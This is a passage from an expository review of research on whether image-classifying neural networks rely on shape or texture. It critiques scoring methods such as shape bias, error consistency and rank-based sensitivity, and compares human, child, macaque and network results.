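Even the youngest children overwhelmingly answered by shape, and Huber and colleagues found no evidence that people change their strategy as they grow up. The three adults scored almost the same as the ten in the original experiment, which suggests that the shorter exposure and the time limit had little effect on the original result. (Three people cannot establish much more than that.)

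However, the scores rise with age, and the share of texture answers falls from about 12% to 3%. Young children may rely on texture a little more than adults do, but guessing could produce the same pattern.

Suppose a child recognises the shape in 160 of 320 conflict images, never recognises a texture, and guesses at random among the 16 categories on the other 160. About ten guesses would match the shape category and about ten the texture category. That gives about 170 shape answers and 10 texture answers, or 94% shape. An adult who recognises the shape in 288 images and guesses on the other 32 would score 99%. Their scores differ by five points, even though neither used texture.

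Young children had trouble with some of the categories. In the study's other experiments, children aged 4 to 6 recognised only 36% of the undistorted pictures of clocks, while adults recognised 97%. The youngest group also provided little data. Only three in five trials showed a conflict image, so each of these children saw about 37 on average. The small rise with age is therefore hard to interpret, but a preference for texture at age four would have been obvious.

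The children chose from the same kind of icons as the adults, so the objection from Burgert and colleagues applies here too. It may apply even more strongly, because the children had unlimited time to compare the icons with what they remembered. The study also doesn't show how the preference begins. Huber and colleagues cite earlier research in which children started to recognise objects by their overall shape during their first two years, well before they would be old enough for this procedure.

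### Two macaques

Macaques have a visual system similar to ours, and researchers can record from their neurons while they look at images. For the conference report *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, Zaidi and Kar (2024) trained two macaques to choose between two object categories at a time, using photographs from ten categories. They then tested the animals on the stylised images.

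When shape and texture agreed, the macaques were right 80 to 89% of the time, depending on the shape. When the two cues conflicted, the results varied widely between pairings. For elephant shapes with chair texture, the macaques chose the shape only 14% of the time. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so they were avoiding "elephant", probably because of the texture if "chair" was the other option. Zaidi and Kar conclude that macaques rely on shape less consistently than people do, and that the macaques' preference depends on the context.

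They also compared the macaques' pattern of confusions on the conflict images with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, and found a consistency of 0.36. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* found that neurons in the same area responded to both shape and texture, but that texture was easier to decode from their activity. The neural responses also grouped images by texture more than by shape. This may help explain why texture influenced the two macaques so much, although having more information about texture in this area does not by itself determine what an animal will choose.

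The macaque result is much weaker evidence than the human one. It comes from only two animals, and the short report highlights one extreme pairing, so it is unclear how often the macaques followed texture overall. The macaques had also learned the categories from photographs, as networks do, whereas people have known elephants and chairs since childhood. Training, rather than species, could therefore explain the difference between the macaques and people.

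Other work suggests that macaques can learn categories without depending on surface texture. *Visual Categorization*, a 2026 commentary in the journal eLife, describes how Zhang, Okazawa and colleagues trained three monkeys on more than ten category tasks, such as telling animate from inanimate objects. The monkeys applied what they had learned to new images, and control tests showed that they were not relying on a single cue such as colour or fur texture. The images did not set shape against texture, so the monkeys might still have followed texture if the two had conflicted.

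## Scoring networks and comparing them with people

People in these experiments pick one of 16 icons, while a network trained on ImageNet assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories, most of them much narrower than "dog" or "boat". Researchers must convert these probabilities into one of the 16 answers before comparing the network with people, and the method they choose can change the answer.

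### From 1,000 outputs to 16 answers

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) introduced the 16 categories and the first method for converting a network's ImageNet output into them. The researchers used WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. A German shepherd is a kind of dog, so the network's probability for "German shepherd" counts towards "dog". Only 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories belong to one of the 16, and the researchers ignored the probabilities for the rest. For the cat with elephant skin, the 26.4% that ResNet-50 gave to the indri, a lemur, does not count because none of the 16 categories includes lemurs.

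The 16 categories differ greatly in size, since ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog alone, so it matters how researchers combine the probabilities within each category. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues added them up, as did Hermann and colleagues. The later papers *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) and *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) averaged them instead.

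A network with 100 categories of dog and two of elephant might be shown an image of a dog with elephant skin. It might assign a probability of 0.4% to each breed of dog, 15% to each kind of elephant, and the remaining 30% to things outside the 16 categories.

| Rule | Dog | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 × 0.4% = 40% | 2 × 15% = 30% | Dog (shape) |
| Average | 0.4% | 15% | Elephant (texture) |

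The argument for averaging is that summing favours categories that contain more of the network's 1,000 classes. With summing, a network that spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes would answer "dog" for every image, because that category contains the most classes.

More formally, a network learns how common things are in its training data. If the 1,000 categories are equally common there, a broad category that contains $n$ of them makes up $n/1000$ of the data, but it makes up 1/16 of the test. To correct for the difference, one multiplies the category's total probability by its frequency in the test and divides by its frequency in training:

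$$\text{total} \times \frac{1/16}{n/1000}$$

Only the total and $n$ differ between categories, so the winning category is the one with the highest average, which is its total divided by $n$. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues therefore call this mapping optimal.

The averaging rule is optimal only if the network's probabilities are trustworthy, which is doubtful for images so unlike its training photographs. Suppose the network gives 90% to one breed of dog, nothing to the other breeds, and 1% to each kind of elephant. The average across all breeds of dog is 0.9%, and the average for elephants is 1%, so the rule chooses "elephant" even though the network was confident that the image showed a dog.

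Researchers could avoid the problem by retraining the network's last layer to choose directly among 16 answers. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues decided against this because their training choices might bias the result. In ShuffleNet, a compact CNN, the last layer holds more than half of the network's parameters, so retraining it would change much of what the researchers wanted to test.

### Shape bias, shape match and texture match

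Once every image has an answer, we can compute three scores. Let $N$ be the number of conflict images, $S$ the number for which the observer named the shape, and $T$ the number for which the observer named the texture.

$$\text{shape match} = \frac{S}{N} \qquad \text{texture match} = \frac{T}{N} \qquad \text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S+T}$$

A ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained on ImageNet had a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore

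$$\frac{11.7}{11.7 + 48.4} = 19.5\%$$

Of the 1,200 conflict images, the network's label matched the shape in about 140 and the texture in about 581. It matched neither in the other 479 (40%), and the shape bias calculation excludes these images.

The table shows the shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019 for four networks, and two later sets of results that Hermann and colleagues report.

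| Network | 2019 paper | Same group, PyTorch versions | Trained by Hermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | – | – |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 25.3% | 28.2% |

All four networks relied mostly on texture, whereas people had a shape bias of 95.9%. But two of the 2019 figures changed substantially when the researchers replaced the original AlexNet and VGG-16, built with the software library Caffe, with versions from a newer library, PyTorch. AlexNet's lead over ResNet-50 in shape bias shrank from 21 percentage points to three. A shape-bias score therefore describes one trained copy of a network rather than its design in general. The 2019 scores are good evidence that these copies relied mostly on texture, but poor evidence about which design relies on it most.

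The choice between summing and averaging seems to have mattered less, at least for ResNet-50. Hermann and colleagues summed the probabilities and obtained 22.1% for the ready-made PyTorch version. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann averaged them and list 21.4% for what appears to be the same network. (The rule could still have changed the answers to many individual images, if the changes roughly cancelled out.)

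### What the ratio leaves out

As in the example from Kim and colleagues, a network with 8% shape matches and 2% texture matches has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The first network's score is less precise because it rests on 120 answers out of 1,200. Its margin of error is about seven percentage points, compared with about two for the second. The true margins are probably wider, because the images reuse a few source pictures.

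The ratio can also rise when a network gets no better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had first learned to tell which way up a photograph was and then had its last layers trained to classify ImageNet images.

| ResNet-50 | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
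| Rotation training | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The shape bias rose by ten points, almost entirely because the network named the texture in fewer images. The shape match rose by less than one point, but a reader who saw only the last column might conclude that rotation training had taught the network to use shape.

An observer who only guessed would match each cue 6.25% of the time, for a shape bias of 50%. A network that recognised nothing would therefore score closer to people than ResNet-50 does. ResNet-50's shape match of 11.7% is less than twice what guessing would give.

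For people, too, the ratio alone hides how often they fail to name the shape. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann report that the ten people in the original experiment named the shape in 62% to 86% of the images, with an average of 77.5%. People almost never preferred the texture, but they failed to name the shape in more than a fifth of the images. Reporting shape match and texture match alongside the ratio shows this and requires no extra data, because researchers already need both counts.

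### Patterns across categories

Two observers can have the same overall shape bias and still differ in which objects they recognise by shape. One might use shape to recognise animals and the other to recognise vehicles. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also plotted shape bias separately for each of the 16 shape categories.

A ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs had an overall shape bias of 81%, well below the human score. In many categories it came close to the human level, so most of the gap must have come from the others. The category scores were informative because a network moderately below the human level in every category could have had the same overall score.

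The scores for single categories are much less reliable than the overall score. Each shape category has only 75 conflict images, made from ten photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50's answer matches one of the two cues in about 60% of images, so each category's score is based on around 45 answers and has a margin of error of about 12 points. A category can also score low because its outlines are hard to recognise or because its images happened to receive very recognisable textures, neither of which has much to do with an observer's general preference for shape or texture.

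A more detailed version of this comparison uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often an observer gave each possible answer to each category. It can show that two observers both mistake bears for dogs, which their overall scores would not. But it pools all the images in a category, so two observers who each name the shape in half of the cat images can look identical even if one succeeds on exactly the images where the other fails.

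### Agreement image by image

To detect a difference of that kind, researchers have to compare answers to the same image. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency, which is high when two observers tend to get the same images right and the same images wrong. It uses Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic that social scientists and doctors use to check whether two people rate things alike.

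The observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. It is misleading by itself because accurate observers must agree often. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never make a mistake on the same one.

The measure therefore compares observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right with probability $p_1p_2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, so the expected agreement is

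$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

The table shows how the answers of two observers, A and B, might overlap if each gets 80 out of 100 images right. The numbers expected by chance are in brackets.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 67 (64) | 13 (16) |
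| A wrong | 13 (16) | 7 (4) |

They agree on 67 + 7 = 74 images. By chance they would agree on 64 + 4 = 68. The error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.06}{0.32} \approx 0.19$$

A value of 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means one tends to succeed where the other fails.

Chance can produce a wider range of values when there are fewer images. With 100 images, two unrelated observers of equal accuracy can reach values up to about 0.2 by luck, so the 0.19 in the example could be due to chance. With 1,280 images, values beyond about 0.06 would be rare. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann noted that a common formula gives the wrong range for chance values, and ran simulations to find the range instead.

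A high score for similar errors doesn't show that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same list. They treat similar errors as necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient. Even people who use the same strategy can make different errors, because they sometimes blink or click too late. A sensible target for a network is therefore the score between two people, rather than the maximum of 1.

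### Error consistency on conflict images

Error consistency requires each image to have a correct answer, but a conflict image has none, so Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann counted an answer as right if it named the shape. They then compared the ten people from the original experiment with each other, with 16 standard CNNs, and with CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the primate visual system.

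| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks agreed with people only slightly more than expected by chance, and more accurate ImageNet networks agreed with people no more than AlexNet did. The designers of CORnet-S meant it to work like a brain, but it agreed with ResNet-50 far more than two people agreed with each other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

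The conclusion may well be right, but on these images the measure adds less evidence than the numbers suggest, because two observers with very different accuracies cannot agree much. People named the shape in 77.5% of images and ResNet-50 in 18%. Even if people also got every one of ResNet-50's successes right, the two would still disagree on 59.5% of images. The highest possible agreement is therefore 40.5%. Chance agreement is 32.4%, so the highest possible error consistency is

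$$\frac{0.405 - 0.324}{1 - 0.324} \approx 0.12$$

A value of 0.068 is more than half the maximum of 0.12, so it is not as low as it first appears. Two people can score much higher, and even the pair who differed most, with accuracies of 62% and 86%, could have reached 0.42. Much of the gap between 0.068 and 0.331 may therefore reflect how rarely ResNet-50 answers by shape, which the shape bias had already shown.

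The same limit affects the comparison on edge drawings, where Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann also found values close to zero. People recognised 87% of these drawings on average and ResNet-50 recognised 14%, so the value for this pair could not have exceeded 0.05. Silhouettes are a fairer test because the accuracies are closer, at 75% for people and 54% for ResNet-50, which allows values up to about 0.55. On silhouettes, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed more with people.

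On the other hand, the analysis may overstate agreement because it used all 1,280 images, including the 80 whose shape and texture come from the same category. People and networks probably both get nearly all of these 80 right. If they did, and their successes on the other 1,200 images were unrelated, the error consistency between a person and ResNet-50 would still be about 0.04. More than half of the reported 0.068 could therefore come from images without a cue conflict. For two networks that are each right 18% of the time, the same effect would produce an error consistency of about 0.3, so the agreement between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 is less extreme than 0.711 suggests, though still high. Leaving out the 80 images would remove this problem.

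Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann also compared versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of stylised training data.

| Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

They take this as a sign that networks which rely on shape make more human-like errors. However, a network that names the shape more often also has accuracy closer to people's, which raises the highest score it can reach. Some of the increase would probably appear even if the network's mistakes had become no more human-like. The network that scored 0.195 had a strong preference for shape but still agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other, so a similar shape bias does not guarantee similar answers to individual images.

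The measure also ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person calls the cat with elephant skin a bear and a network calls it an elephant, the measure counts this as agreement because both are wrong. This loses little information on ordinary photographs, where mistakes are rare, but on conflict images ResNet-50 is "wrong" more than 80% of the time, and most of those answers name the texture. Comparing the actual answers, or at least whether each named the shape, the texture or neither, would make better use of the data.

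### The model-vs-human benchmark

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues combined cue-conflict images with 16 other sets of images to create a public benchmark, model-vs-human. Four of the other sets contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and photographs in the style of paintings. The remaining 12 contain photographs altered in ways such as blurring, rotation or added noise. The human data come from 90 people and 85,120 trials. Everyone in a given experiment saw the same images, so their answers can be compared image by image.

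The benchmark ranks networks by three measures: how far their accuracy is from people's, their observed agreement with people, and their error consistency. For the last two, the researchers compare the network with each person separately and average the results, giving each of the 17 sets equal weight. They leave out the easiest version of each altered set and any version on which people were right less than 20% of the time.

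They tested 52 networks, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text, and Noisy Student, a large CNN whose training used 300 million images with labels generated by another network. Four of the 52 show how differently the measures can turn out:

| Network | Accuracy | Observed agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 76.4% | 0.169 |
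| CLIP | 70.8% | 75.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 66.5% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | 43.4% | 59.7% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student had the highest accuracy and the highest observed agreement with people of all 52 networks, but its error consistency was lower than ResNet-50's and almost the same as AlexNet's. It often agreed with people because both were usually right, but its mistakes were largely unrelated to people's mistakes. CLIP was less accurate but had the highest error consistency. It still agreed with people substantially less than people agreed with each other.

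The average over 17 image sets combines two patterns. On 12 of them, including rotated, noisy and low-contrast photographs, the more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and conflict images), accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. On sketches, CLIP and some other networks with very large training sets agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other.

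For conflict images, "accuracy" again means how often the network names the shape. A network that rarely names the shape cannot score high on error consistency, so the close relationship between the two measures on this set is partly a result of how they are defined. The 12 sets where higher accuracy did not bring higher error consistency are stronger evidence of a difference between networks and people, because each image in them has a correct answer and the best networks recognise at least as many images as people do.

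Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues also used error consistency to investigate why networks agree so much with each other. On conflict images, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.59 with VGG-16, which has a different design but the same training data, and only 0.27 with another ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs. The researchers suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design.

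Their other test of this idea gave a less clear result. They expected ResNet-50 to agree much more with a vision transformer, which is free to learn almost any strategy, than with a BagNet restricted to patches of 9×9 pixels. On silhouettes, its agreement was 0.68 with the transformer and 0.14 with the BagNet, but on conflict images it was 0.48 and 0.44. They acknowledge that the BagNet may be flexible enough to learn ResNet-50's strategy for these images, or that their hypothesis may be wrong. The 80 images without a conflict may also have narrowed the gap, since any network that recognises them gains some agreement with ResNet-50.

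## Two redesigned tests: scoring cues separately and removing one at a time

When ResNet-50 labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", it may be biased towards texture, or style transfer may have left the skin clearer than the cat's outline. Two research groups have tried to avoid this ambiguity by using images without conflicting cues. Kim and colleagues test sensitivity by putting shape and texture in separate images and measuring how well a network recognises each. Burgert and colleagues, who presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, test reliance by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measuring how far accuracy falls. Both groups conclude that a standard ResNet-50 has no strong bias towards texture.

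### Shape images and texture images

Kim and colleagues' test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images, 300 for each of 20 categories based on ImageNet. The researchers chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, hourglasses and iPods, and ten recognised mainly by surface, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. The first ten appear only as shape images and the other ten only as texture images.

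Software turns ordinary photographs into the two kinds of image:

- For a shape image, it finds the object, blurs the surface inside the object's boundary, and traces the remaining contours as white lines on black.
- For a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, avoiding the edge, and rearranges them.

"Shape" here includes an object's distinctive parts as well as its outline. An iPod and a comic book are both rectangles, but the lines inside them differ. "Texture" means a pattern that repeats and stays recognisable in patches of different sizes. The rows of bottles in the 2019 set probably don't qualify as texture, since a small patch might contain only a piece of one bottle.

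The researchers also inspected the images and discarded those with an unclear cue. They repeated their main analysis without this step and reached the same conclusions, so the hand selection does not seem to have produced the results.

### How well people and networks recognise the images

Kim and colleagues tested 88 people online, 66 with the new images and 22 with the 2019 images. Each person answered 100 questions, half about shape and half about texture, after seeing three example photographs of every category. The researchers measured how far people agreed with each other using Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two people. Again, 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

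| Images | Cue | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 0.98 | 99% |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 0.80 | 87% |
| 2019 set | Shape | 0.73 | 78% |
| 2019 set | Texture | 0.29 | 42% |

People recognise the cues in the new images much better, especially the textures. Part of the improvement must come from the choice of categories, because a cheetah has a more distinctive surface than a car. The order of the questions seems to matter little. Eleven people who did the texture questions first scored 96% on shape and 91% on texture.

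The 42% also helps explain why people in the original experiment named the right texture only 14.2% of the time when told to ignore the shapes. They probably had trouble both ignoring the shapes and recognising the textures. Kim's participants named both cues in each image, so they never had to suppress the shape, and they recognised the texture about three times as often. They still failed on more than half of the images. (They had also seen example photographs, which may account for some of the difference.)

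The networks also did better on the new images. On average, the ImageNet-trained CNNs' top guess was right for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. On the 2019 set, with all 1,000 ImageNet categories available, the figures were 4% and 21%.

So people do better on the shape images and CNNs do better on the texture images, which is a milder form of the original contrast. However, white lines on black also look much less like the CNNs' training photographs than patches of real fur do.

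### Scoring by rank

Besides the ratio's blindness to sensitivity, Kim and colleagues object to restricting a network's answer to 16 categories, because the recorded answer may not be the network's first choice. REFINED-BIAS instead uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking. A correct label in first place scores 1, in second place 1/2, and in hundredth place 1/100. The average over all $N$ images is the mean reciprocal rank. If $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for shape image $i$, then

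$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Here is an example with three images of each kind:

| Shape image | Rank | Score | Texture image | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | Strawberry | 1 | 1 |
| Hourglass | 2 | 0.5 | Cheetah | 1 | 1 |
| iPod | 10 | 0.1 | Brain coral | 5 | 0.2 |
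| **Average** | | **0.53** | | | **0.73** |

Kim and colleagues then define texture preference as texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities:

$$\frac{0.73}{0.53 + 0.73} \approx 0.58$$

Guessing contributes very little to these scores. A network that put 1,000 labels in random order would average less than 0.01.

A standard ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.563 and a texture sensitivity of 0.568. Kim and colleagues report its texture preference as 0.49, though these two sensitivities give 0.50. They report 0.77 on the 2019 images, so the same network looks strongly biased towards texture on that test but balanced on theirs.

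Reporting the two sensitivities separately also reveals changes that a ratio can hide. Kim and colleagues tested this with quantisation, which saves memory by storing a network's numbers less precisely. As they reduced several ResNets from 32 bits per number to 2, the networks became less accurate and their shape bias on the 2019 images rose, but on the new images their sensitivity to both cues fell. The rise in shape bias may be mostly due to the networks guessing more, because guessing produces a shape bias of 50%.

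### The reversed verdict on adversarial training

The two tests disagree most sharply about adversarial training, in which a network practises on images with small changes designed to fool it. Kim and colleagues tested 12 ResNet-50s trained in this way, with changes of different sizes. The table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one of the most heavily trained of the 12. (The preferences in the second column follow from the sensitivities.)

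| ResNet-50 | Shape bias, 2019 images | Shape preference, REFINED-BIAS | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 46% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

On the 2019 images, adversarial training seems to have turned a texture-biased network into a shape-biased one. On the new images, the network recognises both cues less well than before and does slightly better with texture than with shape. Across all 12 networks, REFINED-BIAS shows no significant change in preference.

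Kim and colleagues treat the 2019 result as an error, because adversarial training is meant to make networks robust and has no direct connection with shape. But guessing would pull the score towards 50%, so it can't explain a score of 74%. When these networks name one of the two cues in a stylised image, they mostly name the shape. This may be because style transfer creates texture out of fine detail, and adversarial training teaches networks to ignore some kinds of fine detail. The new texture images are photographs of real surfaces, which may be harder to ignore. If so, both measurements could be correct.

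The argument for REFINED-BIAS depends heavily on such cases. Kim and colleagues took five families of training methods, predicted that four would increase shape preference and that adversarial training would not, and checked which test's results matched. REFINED-BIAS matched all five predictions. The 2019 images matched only the one for methods that distort textures during training. These results support the new test only to the extent that the predictions were right, and the one about adversarial training is the least certain.

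The prediction about training on stylised photographs has a stronger basis, since that training is meant to make texture useless. One ResNet-50 was trained on a mixture of stylised and ordinary photographs and then on ordinary ones alone. Its shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS rose from 0.56 to 0.68, so it had become better at recognising shapes. This improvement barely showed on the older test's 2019 images, where its shape bias was 23%, almost the same as an ordinary network's.

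### Separate images cannot show which cue wins

The main drawback of the new design is that the cues no longer compete. Someone might recognise a cat's outline and an elephant's skin equally well in separate pictures and still say "cat" whenever the two appear together. Kim and colleagues argue that their approach gives a better-grounded measure of preference because failure to recognise one cue can't distort it. It does remove that distortion, but their preference score is a ratio of two sensitivities. A value of 0.50 means that ResNet-50 did about equally well on two sets of images, but doesn't show which cue it would follow if they conflicted.

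The two sets also show different objects. A network's shape score comes from hourglasses and iPods and its texture score from strawberries and cheetahs, so the balance between the two scores depends on how hard each set is. If the researchers replaced some of the shape categories with harder ones, the same ResNet-50 would show a texture preference. Their control experiment shows how much the categories matter, because with less distinctive ones, none of the four methods that should promote shape had a significant effect, but adversarial training did.

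Applying the same ratio to the plain accuracies gives a texture preference of 0.47 for people (87% for texture and 99% for shape) and 0.58 for the average CNN (63% and 46%). CNNs still favour texture more than people do, but the gap is much smaller than on the 2019 images. The comparison is approximate because people chose from a short list of categories, while the networks chose from 1,000.

These objections matter less when researchers compare networks with each other, since every network is tested on the same images. The scores are also as expected for a BagNet that can use only patches of 9×9 pixels, which has a texture sensitivity of 0.72 and a shape sensitivity of 0.05. For an absolute comparison of the two cues, it would be better to measure both on the same categories, for example with a cheetah's outline and a cheetah's coat.

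### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues test both cues on the same categories. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories in the original experiment, and altered every photograph in several ways:

- **Patch shuffling** cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. The researchers used a 3×3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape. On an image 224 pixels wide, the squares are about 75 and 37 pixels across.
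- **Bilateral filtering** weakens texture. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those of a similar colour. This smooths out the fur on a dog but mostly preserves the boundary between a brown dog and green grass.
- **Greyscale conversion** removes colour.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The exposure and mask were the same as in the original experiment, but participants chose a written category name instead of an icon, or clicked "not clear". The networks classified the same images.

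The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The "modern" ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained for longer and with more varied alterations of the training images. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN.

| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
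| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. The finer shuffle also lowered people's accuracy the most, though by much less, and CLIP's results were closest to theirs. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape.

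Results from another field suggest that the filter was strong enough to reveal a reliance on texture. The researchers trained ResNet-50s to classify satellite and aerial images, where categories such as farmland have distinctive surfaces. The same kind of filtering substantially reduced the networks' accuracy.

The small loss for ordinary photographs may be partly due to how the researchers chose them. They mostly selected the images that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence, and these may contain several strong cues at once, so that losing one does little harm. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept only 62% of its accuracy on average after texture smoothing, and 24% after the 6×6 shuffle. Telling similar breeds of dog apart probably requires more texture than telling a dog from a boat. Even so, shuffling did more damage than smoothing in 88%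 of the categories. (Corn, zebras and stone walls were among those that depended unusually little on local shape.)

The scoring also made the networks look somewhat less robust than people. A network's answer counted as correct only if its total probability for the right category exceeded 50%. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, the order of the cues didn't change, but the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, nearly the same as people.

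### Did shuffling do more damage than smoothing?

Burgert and colleagues measured the strength of their alterations on a scale where the original image scores 1. Texture scores reflect fine detail and local contrast, and shape scores reflect how well the edges match those of the original.

| Alteration | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 6×6 shuffle | 1.00 | 0.18 |

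The filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. We would therefore expect larger losses after shuffling even if a network relied on both cues equally.

But the numbers exaggerate the difference, because the shape measures compare edges position by position. Jiang and colleagues show that moving a whole picture five pixels to the side sharply lowers the shape scores, though the object is as easy to recognise as before. Shuffling moves almost every edge, so the 0.18 would be low even if most of the contours inside each square were still intact. Keeping half of the texture therefore can't be compared directly with keeping a fifth of the shape.

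Like the 3×3 shuffle, the 6×6 shuffle rearranges the whole object, so the drop to 28% reflects the loss of both global and local shape. The 6×6 shuffle can also break up coarse textures, such as large spots or folds of skin. This could easily leave the texture score at 1.00, since the score depends on fine detail and on contrast within windows of 11×11 pixels.

Even a network that ignored the arrangement of its patches would have trouble with these images. A BagNet's 33×33-pixel patch fits entirely inside a 37-pixel square in only a few positions, so about 98% of the patches would include a cut. A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that ResNet-50 uses larger features than a BagNet does.

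The cuts also add sharp lines that photographs don't contain. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines from a shuffled image onto the original, leaving everything else in place. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle, so the lines account for roughly half of the loss. As Burgert and colleagues point out, the lines don't explain the whole loss, and they also interrupt some of the object's contours. The lines had a much smaller effect on ConvNeXtV2, which scored 91% with the lines alone. Some of the standard ResNet-50's apparent reliance on local shape is probably sensitivity to artificial edges.

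### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to put the two kinds of removal on a common scale. They used a benchmark built like Burgert's, with 800 images from the same 16 categories, and estimated how much each alteration blurred the differences between categories:

- They described every image by a fixed set of measurements of its detail at different scales and positions, without using a neural network.
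- From the unaltered images, they found the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
- They calculated separability, $J$, by dividing the spread between the category averages by the spread within the categories.
- They repeated the calculation for the altered images and took the proportional loss, which they call the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI).

$$SDI = 1 - \frac{J_{altered}}{J_{original}}$$

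If an alteration reduces $J$ from 2 to 1.5, for example, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues then compared texture and shape removal at similar SDI values, and all five CNNs kept less accuracy when texture was removed. The researchers conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert's conclusion.

But they also changed the alterations. They replaced patch shuffling with a distortion that stretches the image like a sheet of rubber, and the bilateral filter with a Gaussian blur. Four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from stretching at the representative settings they tested before matching the damage. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after stretching. So the new scale can't be the only reason for the reversal. Unlike patch shuffling, stretching keeps neighbouring parts connected and adds no straight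 cuts, and Gaussian blur damages contours more than the bilateral filter does.

One weakness of the scale is that Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 images to find the best measurements and to calculate the original separability. With up to 512 dimensions to choose from, the measurements could separate the images partly by accidental details. An alteration could then raise the SDI by disturbing those details, even if it removed little that helps anyone recognise the object. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the measurements and alterations they used. Matching the damage is a good idea, but so far it mainly shows that the ranking of shape and texture can change with the method of removal.

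### Kayyam's minimal images

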